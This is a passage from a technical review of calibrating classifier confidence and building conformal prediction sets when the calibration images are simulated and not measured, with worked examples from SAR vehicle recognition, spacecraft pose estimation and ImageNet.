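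*Train Smarter, Not Harder* (2026) compares two ways of updating text classifiers as new labelled examples arrive: fine-tuning the existing network, or training again from the original starting point. The temperature fitted on separate validation data was 2.29 for the fine-tuned networks and 0.97 for the retrained ones. Fine-tuning had therefore made the networks strongly overconfident, while the retrained networks needed almost no correction. After temperature scaling, all the networks had an ECE of 2.5% to 3.0%. Fine-tuning on radar images may affect confidence differently, but this result is a good reason to set aside some measured images for calibration after fine-tuning.

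### Measured images, ensembles and confusers

In *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection*, Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio (2025) asked whether many networks trained on simulated images could replace measured data. They used an extended version of SAMPLE with ten target types and several types of confuser. The training set contained simulated images of all ten targets and three confuser types, plus 0 to 250 measured images. Another group of confusers appeared only in the test.

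Each network learned to produce long feature vectors for targets and short ones for confusers, and the program rejected an image as unknown if its vector was too short. Flynn and colleagues trained 25 networks for each number of measured images. They combined the networks' outputs by averaging them or by feeding them into another small network, a method they call Weighted Model Calibration. Despite its name, this method does not adjust confidence to match accuracy.

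| Measured training images | Networks | Accuracy on targets | AUROC, targets and confusers | Accuracy on all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 43% | 0.82 | 41% |
| 0 | 25, averaged | 35% | 0.80 | 32% |
| 0 | 25, combined by a network | 33% | 0.81 | 39% |
| 250 | 1 | 86% | 0.91 | 71% |
| 250 | 25, averaged | 92% | 0.95 | 74% |
| 250 | 25, combined by a network | 92% | 0.95 | 76% |

A single network trained with 250 measured images, about 19 for each of the 13 types in the training set, did far better than 25 networks trained without any. Without measured images, averaging networks lowered accuracy on targets from 43% to 35%. Inkawhich and colleagues had reached more than 95% with ensembles trained only on simulated images, but their individual networks were already much more accurate. If most networks assign an image to the same wrong type, averaging can make the ensemble wrong even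 when the other networks are right.

The averaging method also affects confidence. Flynn and colleagues averaged the networks' raw scores before applying the softmax, which gives very confident networks more influence. In the earlier example of five networks, averaging the raw scores gives 64% for "tank", compared with 59% when averaging the probabilities.

The figures for 250 measured images may be somewhat too high. Flynn and colleagues drew these images from each type and tested on the remaining measured ones, so some test images probably showed the same vehicle from almost the same direction as a training image. Flynn and colleagues did not report ECE or any other measure of calibration.

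### When only some vehicles have measured images

If an army has measured images of its own vehicles but only simulated images of a foreign tank, adding the measured images to the training set might make the classifier worse at recognizing the foreign tank.

*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) reports such an effect with gaps in the viewing angle. Shaya trained networks on measured images of the 40 civilian vehicles in ATRNet-STAR and tested them on images from another downward viewing angle. When the two angles differed by 45°, accuracy was 22.4% if no vehicle had training images at the test angle. If most vehicles had such images, accuracy on the few without them was 9.0%, and most images of those few were misclassified as vehicles that had them.

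Something similar could happen if most vehicles have measured training images and the foreign tank has only simulated ones. The network could learn that measured speckle indicates one of the army's own vehicles, because no training image of the foreign tank contains it. Shaya's data were all measured, so this is a conjecture. A calibration set of the army's own vehicles would not reveal the problem, since the network would be accurate on them.

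### A calibration set of simulated and measured images

With only a few measured images to spare for calibration, a developer may be tempted to add them to a large simulated calibration set. The two-class model shows why this achieves little. Its confidence before correction is always 0.88, and its accuracy is 99% on simulated images and 62% on measured ones. If measured images make up a share $s$ of the calibration set, the fitted confidence equals the accuracy on the whole set:

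$$\hat q = (1-s)\cdot 0.99 + s\cdot 0.62$$

| Measured share of calibration set | Fitted $T$ | Confidence | ECE on measured images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.44 | 0.99 | 0.37 |
| 5% | 0.57 | 0.97 | 0.35 |
| 20% | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 1.41 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| 80% | 2.44 | 0.69 | 0.07 |
| 100% | 4.1 | 0.62 | 0 |

When measured images make up 5% of the images used to fit the correction, the corrected model's confidence is 0.97, but its true chance of being right is 0.62. This error of 35 points is only two points smaller than with no measured images. When the share is below about 30%, the correction still raises confidence above the original 0.88, so the developer would do better not to correct the model. Fitting the correction on the measured images alone gives the right confidence on average, even though it uses far fewer images.

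Pooling several kinds of image is an established method. *Confidence Calibration for Domain Generalization under Covariate Shift* (2021) uses it as a baseline, called set-level calibration, which fits one temperature on small samples from several domains. The mixture is meant to be more likely to resemble an unfamiliar domain than the training domain alone. Each domain has equal weight, however many images it has. In the two-class model, equal weighting would give the result for a share of 50%, which is better than simple pooling but still leaves an ECE of 0.19.

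Simulated images can still be useful when there are very few measured ones, because they make the fit less dependent on chance. Let $a$ be the accuracy on measured images, $b$ the difference in accuracy between simulated and measured images, and $n$ the number of measured images. If there are so many simulated images that chance hardly affects them, the expected squared error of the fitted confidence is

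$$(1-s)^2\,b^2 + s^2\,\frac{a(1-a)}{n}$$

where $s$ is now the weight of the measured images in the fit. The first term is the error caused by the simulated images, and the second is the sampling error of the measured ones. Their sum is smallest at

$$s^{*} = \frac{b^2}{b^2 + a(1-a)/n}$$

With $a = 0.62$ and $b = 0.37$, the best weight for the measured images is 74% when there are five of them and 97% when there are 50. The simulated images should get more weight when they match the measured ones more closely. In Camus and colleagues' test with a simulated copy of MSTAR, accuracy was 93.6% on the copy and about 87% on measured images. For a similar two-class model with these accuracies, the best weight for 50 measured images is about 66%. The developer does not know $b$ in advance, but if a few measured images show a large drop in accuracy, the simulated ones should get little or no weight.

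### How many measured images a correction needs

Taking the calibration set from the conditions in which the classifier will be used is an old recommendation. *A Novel Unsupervised Post-Processing Calibration Method for DNNS* (2019) calls this TS-Target and presents it as a way to make temperature scaling work after a change of domain. It also warns about wrong labels. If 5% of the labels are wrong in a two-class problem, a classifier with a true accuracy of 62% appears to have an accuracy of about 61%, so the fit hardly changes. A classifier with a true accuracy of 99% appears to have 94%, and temperature scaling then makes it underconfident.

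The number of images needed depends on how precisely they fix the accuracy. For $n$ independent images, the 95% margin is approximately

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

In the two-class model, the fitted confidence equals the accuracy on the calibration set, so this is also the margin for the confidence.

| Measured calibration images | Margin at 62% accuracy | Margin at 90% accuracy | Chance of no errors at 90% accuracy |
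|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±21 points | ±13 points | 12% |
| 50 | ±13 points | ±8 points | 0.5% |
| 200 | ±7 points | ±4 points | almost 0 |
| 1,000 | ±3 points | ±2 points | almost 0 |

Fifty measured images give a rough correction. At 62% accuracy, the fitted confidence will usually lie between 0.49 and 0.75, and even 0.75 is much closer to 0.62 than the 0.97 from the pooled set is. With 200 images, the range narrows to 0.55–0.69.

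The fitted temperature looks much less certain than the confidence. With 200 images, this range of confidence corresponds to temperatures from about 2.5 to 9.4, because even a large change in a high temperature barely alters a confidence that is already near 0.5. Two fitted temperatures can therefore differ greatly with little practical effect.

A more accurate classifier has a smaller margin, but it is also more likely to make no errors on a small calibration set. When it makes none, the fitted temperature falls towards zero and confidence rises. With calibration sets of 20 images, this happens 12% of the time at 90% accuracy and 36% of the time at 95%. The limit of $T \ge 1$ described earlier prevents this rise in confidence.

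Detecting that a correction has failed takes fewer images than fitting a new one. Suppose the two-class model's confidence is 0.99 after a correction fitted on simulated images, and the developer tests it on ten independent measured images. If the true accuracy were 99%, two or more errors would occur only 0.4% of the time. If it were 62%, they would occur 94% of the time. Ten images are therefore usually enough to reveal such a large failure. For a smaller gap, like the one between 93.6% and 87%, the developer needs about 100 images just to bring the 95% margin of error down to the size of the gap.

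Experiments on ordinary pictures also show that a single temperature can be fitted with relatively little data. *Auditing Routing Entropy as an Uncertainty Signal in Attention-Residual Transformers* (2026) reports that on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, temperature scaling left an ECE of 1.1% when fitted on 5,000 images and 2.4% when fitted on 250. Two methods that adjust confidence using a second signal had a similar ECE with 5,000 images but about 3.5% with 250. All the images came from the same collection, so the test does not address the difficulty of getting representative images.

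*CalArena* (2026), a large comparison of recalibration methods, likewise recommends simple functions when the calibration set is small. On measured MSTAR images, *Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks* found temperature scaling the most consistent of the standard methods at every size of training set, while isotonic regression helped little or made calibration worse. The results of Bayesian Binning into Quantiles (BBQ) depended heavily on its settings. With 10% of the training data, changing how strongly BBQ smooths bins with few samples reduced ECE from 0.30 to 0.06. A developer with few measured images could not choose such a setting reliably.

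Checking calibration takes more images than fitting a temperature. *The Verification Tax* (2026) shows that the error of a fitted temperature is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labelled examples, so halving the error takes four times as many. It estimates that measuring ECE without assuming a formula for the miscalibration takes about 20 times as much data as temperature scaling. By that ratio, a developer who fits a temperature on 50 images would need about 1,000 to check ECE with equal precision. The estimate applies to classifiers that rarely make errors, and it assumes that a single temperature can describe their miscalibration.

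### Many images of one vehicle

The margins above assume that images are independent, but radar images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are not. Shaya calls them near-duplicates and so avoids splitting datasets at random. If the classifier misclassifies a T-72 at 40°, it will often misclassify the same tank at 41°, so the second image adds little information about accuracy.

A standard formula from survey sampling gives a rough idea of the loss. If $n$ images come in groups of $m$ neighbours, and $r$ is the correlation between errors within a group, the images are worth

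$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\,r}$$

independent ones. Take 200 images in 20 groups of ten, with an assumed correlation of 0.5. They are worth about 36 independent images, and at 62% accuracy the margin grows from 7 to 16 points. In that case, 50 images of different vehicles in different places would be more useful than the 200.

The loss of effective sample size can be large. In the rescue-arena experiment by Argüello Ron and colleagues, the uncertainty interval for the change in ECE was three times as wide when they resampled whole images instead of individual patches, which corresponds to about a ninth of the effective sample size.

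More images of the same tank also cannot show how accurate the classifier will be on another tank of the same type. In the tests by Camus and colleagues described earlier, accuracy on the T-72 was 21 points lower when the training and test images showed different individual tanks, so confidence calibrated on one tank could be about 21 points too high for another.

The scene can matter even more than the vehicle. Shaya trained a network on measured ATRNet-STAR images from sandstone and bare soil. It correctly classified 96.8% of held-out measured images from the same scenes, but only 22.8% of those from the city, the factory site and the woodland. A developer using a calibration set from the training scenes would aim for an average confidence of about 0.97, far above the accuracy in the new scenes.

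The network did worse in new scenes partly because it had learned to recognise the background. With the vehicle blacked out, it was still right on 75.6% of images from the training scenes, but on only 6.9% from the new scenes. Showing the network only the vehicle, in both training and testing, raised accuracy in the new scenes to 30.8%, so most of the loss had other causes. A network that started from SARATR-X, which was pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, relied more on the background than one pretrained on photographs and was right on only 16.8% of images from new scenes.

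The developer should therefore keep neighbouring images in the same set when dividing measured data and, where possible, use different vehicles and places for training than for calibration. If the only measured images come from one flight over one vehicle, holding back a continuous range of directions is better than holding back every second image, although the calibration set will still contain only that vehicle and place.

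### Dividing a small set of measured images

The two-class model also illustrates the benefit of each use. Correcting its temperature on measured images leaves its accuracy at 62% and gives a log loss of 0.66. Suppose the developer instead uses all the measured images for fine-tuning, which raises accuracy to 86% but leaves confidence at 0.99. The log loss is then 0.65, hardly any better, because each error made at 0.99 confidence adds so much to the loss. With an accuracy of 86% and a confidence of 0.86, the log loss would be 0.40. It therefore makes sense to use some images for each purpose if there are enough.

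Cross-validation lets the developer use every measured image for both training and calibration. With 100 images in five groups of 20, the developer fine-tunes five networks, each on four of the groups, and records each network's scores on the remaining group. The developer then fits one temperature to all 100 predictions, each made by a network that was not trained on that image. According to Mattei and Loureiro, the Scikit-learn library now offers temperature scaling in its calibration tool, which supports this kind of cross-validation.

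The temperature was fitted to networks trained on 80 measured images each. A final network trained on all 100 may be slightly more accurate and need a slightly different temperature. Averaging the five networks' predictions instead avoids another round of training, but lowers confidence when their predictions differ. Neither choice leaves any measured images for a final test, and the developer must again keep neighbouring images in the same group.

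In *Calibrated confidences and prediction sets for open set SAR ATR*, a US Air Force Research Laboratory paper on military radar targets, Chakravarthy, Ashby and Zelnio (2024) used a small amount of measured data for both training and calibration in a transfer-learning setting. They calibrated confidence for tests with only known vehicles and for tests that included unknown ones. According to Flynn and colleagues, the paper used adversarial reciprocal points learning, a training method meant to reduce errors on unknown types. The abstract gives neither the number of measured images nor the calibration error, so it doesn't show how few images are enough. It also describes using the calibrated confidences to build prediction sets that include the true target at an error rate chosen by the user.

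## Prediction sets when the calibration images are simulated

A classifier can return a prediction set, such as "T-72 or T-62", instead of a single class with a confidence. Chakravarthy and colleagues built sets of this kind for military radar targets. The developer chooses how often the set should contain the true class, for example on 90% of images, and a method called conformal prediction finds the threshold that achieves this rate. The method works with any trained network, even one whose confidence is not calibrated. But it needs labelled calibration images, and if these are simulated, the sets can miss the true class far more often than the developer intended.

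### Score, threshold and set

Split conformal prediction, the standard version, has three steps:

1. **Score.** The developer chooses a score $s(x, y)$ that is high when class $y$ fits image $x$ badly. A simple choice is 1 minus the probability that the network gives to $y$. The developer calculates the score of the true class for each of $n$ calibration images.
2. **Threshold.** If $\alpha$ is the miss rate the developer accepts, the threshold $\tau$ is the score in position $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, counted from the smallest. The brackets mean rounding up.
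3. **Set.** For a new image, the set contains every class whose score is at most $\tau$.

With 99 calibration images and $\alpha = 0.10$, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If this score is 0.85, the set includes every class with a probability of at least 0.15. For a new image to which the network gives probabilities of 0.55 for T-72, 0.30 for T-62 and 0.10 for BMP-2, the set is "T-72 or T-62".

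The share of sets that contain the true class is their coverage (not to be confused with emission coverage). Conformal prediction guarantees that

$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P\bigl(Y \in C(X)\bigr) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

where $C(X)$ is the set for a new image $X$ with true class $Y$. The upper limit also requires that no two scores are equal. The proof only uses ranks. If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its score is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ positions among all the scores. The chance that it is one of the $k$ smallest is therefore $k/(n+1)$, which is at least $1-\alpha$.

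The coverage guarantee requires the calibration images and the new image to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable. Simulated calibration images and a measured new image are not exchangeable. If the network makes more errors on measured images, the new image's score tends to rank near the top among the calibration scores, and the threshold is too low.

The two-class model from the theory section shows how far coverage can fall. Its confidence is always 0.88, so the true class has a score of 0.12 when the model is right and 0.88 when it is wrong. On simulated images, 99% of the scores are 0.12, so the threshold for a 95% target is also 0.12, and every set contains only the predicted class. On measured images, these sets contain the true class 62% of the time.

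Calibrating this model on measured images restores coverage but makes the sets useless. More than a third of the scores are then 0.88, so the threshold rises to 0.88 and every set contains both classes. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) describes the same trade-off, in which a higher coverage target requires larger sets and a target of 100% requires every set to contain all classes.

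### How many measured images a threshold needs

The position $k$ can't be higher than $n$, because there are only $n$ scores. This gives the smallest usable calibration set:

$$(n+1)(1-\alpha) \le n \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{1}{\alpha} - 1$$

With fewer images, only a prediction set containing every class meets the target. The last column of the table applies if the developer wants the target to hold for each of ten vehicles separately, which requires a separate threshold for each one.

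| Target coverage | Measured images, one threshold | Measured images, ten thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 90 |
| 95% | 19 | 190 |
| 99% | 99 | 990 |

All 539 measured images in SAMPLE's usual test set would therefore be too few for separate 99% thresholds.

At these minimum sizes the threshold is the highest score, so one mislabelled image can set it. The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets the developer could have drawn. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) shows that the coverage of a single threshold varies widely when the calibration set is small. For a 90% target and scores without ties, the standard deviation of the coverage is about 9 percentage points with nine images, 3 points with 99 and 1 point with 999. With nine images, there is a 13% chance that the true coverage is below 80%. Measured images of one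 tank from neighbouring directions increase this variation.

### Sets for the terrain classifier

Argüello Ron and colleagues built prediction sets for their terrain classifier from the simulated validation images of the rescue arena. They used a score called APS (adaptive prediction sets), which adds up the class probabilities from the most likely class down to the class being scored. In the tank example above, the score would be 0.55 for T-72 and 0.85 for T-62.

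This score fails when a network puts nearly all its probability on one class, as the terrain classifier does whether it is right or wrong. The sum is then almost 1 from the first class onwards. Of the 16,673 calibration scores, 87% were within one ten-millionth of 1, so the threshold was 1 for every target. Since no class can score above 1, every set contained all five classes. The same happened on simulated test images, so the change to real photographs did not cause this.

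Weighted conformal prediction gave the same result. It weights the calibration scores by importance, which restores the coverage guarantee under covariate shift if the weights are correct. But only about 12% of the scores were clearly below 1. Even if all of these had received the largest weight and the others the smallest, they would have made up at most 61% of the total weight. The lowest coverage target was 80%, so weighting could not have brought the threshold clearly below 1.

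Two other methods produced smaller sets. The table shows coverage and average set size on the real patches.

| Method | Target 95% | Target 90% | Target 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split or weighted | 100%, 5.0 classes | 100%, 5.0 classes | 100%, 5.0 classes |
| Temperature chosen for small sets | 100%, 5.0 classes | 93.0%, 4.0 classes | 79.4%, 2.5 classes |
| Adaptive | 95.7%, 4.2 classes | 90.7%, 3.5 classes | 80.6%, 2.5 classes |

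A temperature of about 12 spreads out the probabilities before scoring, so fewer scores are close to 1. With a 90% target, this method covered only 86.2% of the simulated test patches, possibly because the calibration and test images differed. Both sets were small, although they came from the same simulator.

Adaptive conformal inference changes the accepted miss rate while the classifier is running. After each patch it sets

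$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - e_t)$$

where $e_t$ is 1 if the last set missed the true class and 0 if not. With $\gamma = 0.01$ and a 90% target, each miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.009, which tends to enlarge the next sets, and each success raises it by 0.001. In the long run this brings coverage close to the target however poor the scores are, so reaching the target is little evidence that the classifier is reliable.

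Set size is a better test of how much the adaptive method achieved. A program that gave all five classes for a random 78% of the real patches and only the predicted class for the rest would also have 90.7% coverage, with an average of 4.1 classes per set. The adaptive sets averaged 3.5 classes, so they carried some information about the terrain, but not much.

The adaptive method also needs the true class after every prediction. A walking robot might learn what it has just stepped on, but an analyst of radar images seldom finds out which vehicle each one showed. Dolgov rejects the method for spacecraft navigation because nobody can supply the true class in orbit.

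### A spacecraft in simulated and real light

The clearest measurements of coverage lost between simulated and real images come from pose estimation, where the network estimates an object's position and orientation. *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada, 2026) uses SPEED+, a dataset with 59,960 rendered images of the Tango satellite and 9,531 photographs of a physical mock-up. The Lightbox group has 6,740 photographs taken in soft light, and the Sunlamp group has 2,791 taken in harsh light that causes glare.

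Their network, trained only on rendered images, finds 11 known points on the satellite. For each point $k$ it gives a location $q_k$ and a probability $p_k$. If $y_k$ is the true location, the score of an image is

$$s = \max_k \; p_k \,\lVert y_k - q_k \rVert$$

The score is highest when the network predicts a point with high confidence but far from its true location. The threshold $\tau$ gives each point a disk of radius $\tau/p_k$, and the prediction set consists of all poses that place every point inside its disk.

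Chenni and colleagues first set the threshold using rendered images. They then used CycleGAN, an image-translation network trained on rendered images and unlabelled photographs, to make the rendered calibration images look like the photographs. CycleGAN altered light and texture but largely preserved the satellite's shape and position, so the original pose labels still applied. They did not change the pose network. The table shows coverage on the photographs.

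| Target | Lightbox, rendered | Lightbox, translated | Sunlamp, rendered | Sunlamp, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 96.6% | 94.5% | 96.8% | 93.7% |
| 90% | 80.4% | 93.6% | 66.0% | 92.9% |
| 80% | 31.2% | 92.8% | 10.6% | 91.3% |
| 70% | 10.4% | 92.1% | 1.5% | 87.9% |

With rendered calibration images, coverage met the 95% target but fell far short of the 90% target. A developer who had tested only the 95% target would have wrongly concluded that the calibration carried over to photographs. With translated images, coverage stayed around 90% even when the target was 70%. Chenni and colleagues take this to mean that most photographs score well below all the thresholds, while the network fails so badly on a few that they score above all of them.

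Users can see some misses, because incompatible disks leave no possible pose and the set is empty. Other misses produce a set that looks normal but excludes the true pose. At the 90% target with rendered calibration images, this happened for 8.0% of Lightbox photographs and 18.1% of Sunlamp photographs. Translation reduced both shares to 2.9% but made the sets much larger. In two example photographs, the median disk radius grew from about 11 pixels to between 86 and 111.

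Chenni and colleagues also give a lower bound on coverage after an imperfect translation:

$$P\bigl(Y \in C(X)\bigr) \;\ge\; 1-\alpha-d_{\mathrm{TV}}(P, Q)$$

Here $P$ and $Q$ are the distributions of the scores on translated and real images, and $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ assign to the same event. The translated images therefore don't have to look real, as long as the network makes similar errors on them. But a developer can't calculate $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$ without labelled real images, so the bound gives no guarantee in practice.

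The test conditions favoured CycleGAN, because it learned from photographs in the same two groups that served as test images. The method is also harder to apply to target recognition. A satellite's pose depends on its geometry, which translation can preserve. If translating a radar image moved or removed some bright points, a simulated T-72 could resemble a T-62 but still be labelled "T-72". For a foreign tank with no measured images, the translator would have to learn from images of other vehicles.

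Dolgov used the same photographs with a simpler network and found larger losses of coverage. After the network was fine-tuned on rendered images, its 90% regions, calibrated on 1,000 rendered images, contained the true orientation in 21% to 38% of Lightbox photographs. For one version of the network, restoring 90% coverage on Sunlamp would require widening the region from about 0.5 to 2.8 radians, which would cover 78% of all possible orientations. Adjusting part of the network to unlabelled photographs made it more accurate but raised Sunlamp coverage only to between 11% and 20%, because the threshold still came from rendered images.

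### A few real scores and many generated ones

A developer with 15 measured images of each vehicle has too few for a 95% threshold, but can produce thousands of simulated ones. Bashari, Lotan and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference*, combine the two in a way that limits the damage if the simulated images are poor. In effect, their method takes the threshold from the simulated scores but keeps it between two of the measured scores:

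$$\tau = \max\bigl\{\min\{\tilde\tau,\; S_{(a)}\},\; S_{(b)}\bigr\}$$

Here $\tilde\tau$ is essentially the ordinary threshold from the simulated scores, and $S_{(a)}$ and $S_{(b)}$ are the $a$-th and $b$-th smallest measured scores.

To find these positions, the method gives each measured score a window of ranks among the simulated scores. If both kinds of score had the same distribution, the measured score would fall within its window with a probability of at least $1-\beta$. Position $b$ is the last one whose window ends at or below the simulated threshold, and $a$ is the last one whose window starts at or below it.

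With 15 measured images, 1,000 simulated ones and $\beta = 0.4$, a 90% target gives $b = 13$ and $a = 15$. A new measured score is equally likely to take any of the 16 positions among the 15 measured calibration scores, so coverage lies between 13/16 (81%) and 15/16 (94%), however bad the simulated images are. For a 95% target, $b = 15$ and there is no upper limit, so coverage lies between 94% and 100%. These bounds require the measured calibration and test images to be exchangeable. They would not hold if the developer pooled the measured and simulated scores.

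Bashari and colleagues also prove a bound for simulated scores whose distribution is close to that of the measured ones. If $\varepsilon$ measures the difference between the two distributions and $N$ is the number of simulated images, coverage lies between $1-\alpha-\beta-\varepsilon$ and $1-\alpha+\beta+\varepsilon+1/(N+1)$. With $\beta = 0.4$ and a 90% target, this bound allows coverage as low as 50% even when the distributions are identical, so the bound from ranks is more useful here.

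They tested the method on photographs from 30 ImageNet classes. Each class had its own threshold, along with 15 real calibration photographs and 1,000 pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion. The table shows six of the classes at a 95% target. With only the real photographs for calibration, every prediction set contained all 30 classes.

| Class | Coverage, generated only | Coverage, combined | Set size, generated only | Set size, combined |
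|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coral fungus | 98.7% | 98.8% | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| Bulbul (a songbird) | 98.4% | 98.6% | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Lighter | 95.2% | 96.8% | 3.9 | 5.8 |
| White wolf | 80.5% | 93.9% | 2.1 | 3.7 |
| Siberian husky | 56.7% | 94.1% | 2.3 | 4.2 |
| Admiral | 0.6% | 93.6% | 3.6 | 5.8 |

When only generated pictures were used for calibration, coverage reached the target in eight of the 30 classes and was below 85% in seven. The admiral class is an extreme case, probably because the prompt was ambiguous. In ImageNet the name means a butterfly, but the prompt was just "a photo of a" followed by the class name, so the generator may have drawn naval officers. A simulator with the wrong CAD model could cause the same kind of error.

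Switching to a second generator, FLUX, changed which classes failed. With calibration on generated pictures alone, coverage fell from 95.2% to 67.0% for the lighter and rose from 91.6% to 99.2% for the kuvasz, a breed of dog. Good coverage of a class with one simulator may therefore not carry over to another.

The combined method helps less than the table suggests, because the developer could instead use the ordinary method with a slightly lower target. With 15 real photographs and a 90% target, the ordinary method's threshold is the highest of the photographs' scores, and the combined method's threshold for a 95% target is never lower than that. For the lighter, the ordinary method with a 90% target had 94.2% coverage and 5.4 classes per set. The combined method with a 95% target had 96.8% coverage and 5.8 classes per set, so the generated pictures added 2.6 points of coverage.

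At a 90% coverage target, the combined method can make prediction sets smaller but can also lower coverage. For the lighter, it reduced the average set from 5.4 to 3.9 classes, with 89.6% coverage. For the husky, coverage was 94% with real photographs alone and 80% with the combined method. A developer who already has enough measured images for the ordinary threshold should therefore use the simulated ones only if smaller sets are worth the risk of lower coverage.

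### What a set tells an operator

A recalibrated confidence of 0.55 for "T-72" means that the answer is wrong nearly half the time, but it doesn't name the alternatives, as the set "T-72 or T-62" does. An operator who only needs to know whether the vehicle is a tank can act on that set, but not on "T-72 or truck". *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) adds that the sets grow when the model is less certain, whereas a list of the three most likely classes is the same length for easy and hard images. This advantage depends on the scores, as the terrain classifier showed.

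A 90% target applies to the average over all sets, so some kinds of set can be right less often. Suppose 60 of 100 sets contain one class, which is correct in 51 of them, and the other 40 contain all classes and therefore always include the correct one. Coverage is 91%, but an operator who acts only on single-class sets is right 85% of the time. For that decision, a confidence calibrated on measured images is more useful, because it applies to the answer the operator is about to use.

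Average coverage can also be high when the sets often miss one vehicle. If ten vehicles are equally common and the sets cover nine of them 95% of the time and the T-72 only 45% of the time, average coverage is 90%. In the ImageNet test, calibrating on generated pictures alone gave an average coverage of 86% over the 30 classes, but coverage for the admiral was below 1%. A separate threshold for each class prevents this only if the calibration images of that class are representative.

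The same problem occurs with viewing conditions. On rendered images, Dolgov's 90% regions contained the satellite's true position for 93% of the nearest fifth of targets and 81% of the farthest fifth. On Sunlamp photographs, the figures were 58% and 0.1%. *How Synthetic Labels Improve Conformal Prediction* (2026) addresses such differences by using many synthetic labels to learn how uncertainty varies between inputs. A small trusted sample corrects the resulting bias, and a separate trusted sample sets the final threshold. This improved coverage across inputs on eight benchmarks, but all eight involved predicting numbers rather than classes.

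The coverage guarantee does not apply to confusers, because a prediction set can contain only classes the classifier was trained on. A single-class set for a confuser looks the same to the operator as one for a known target.
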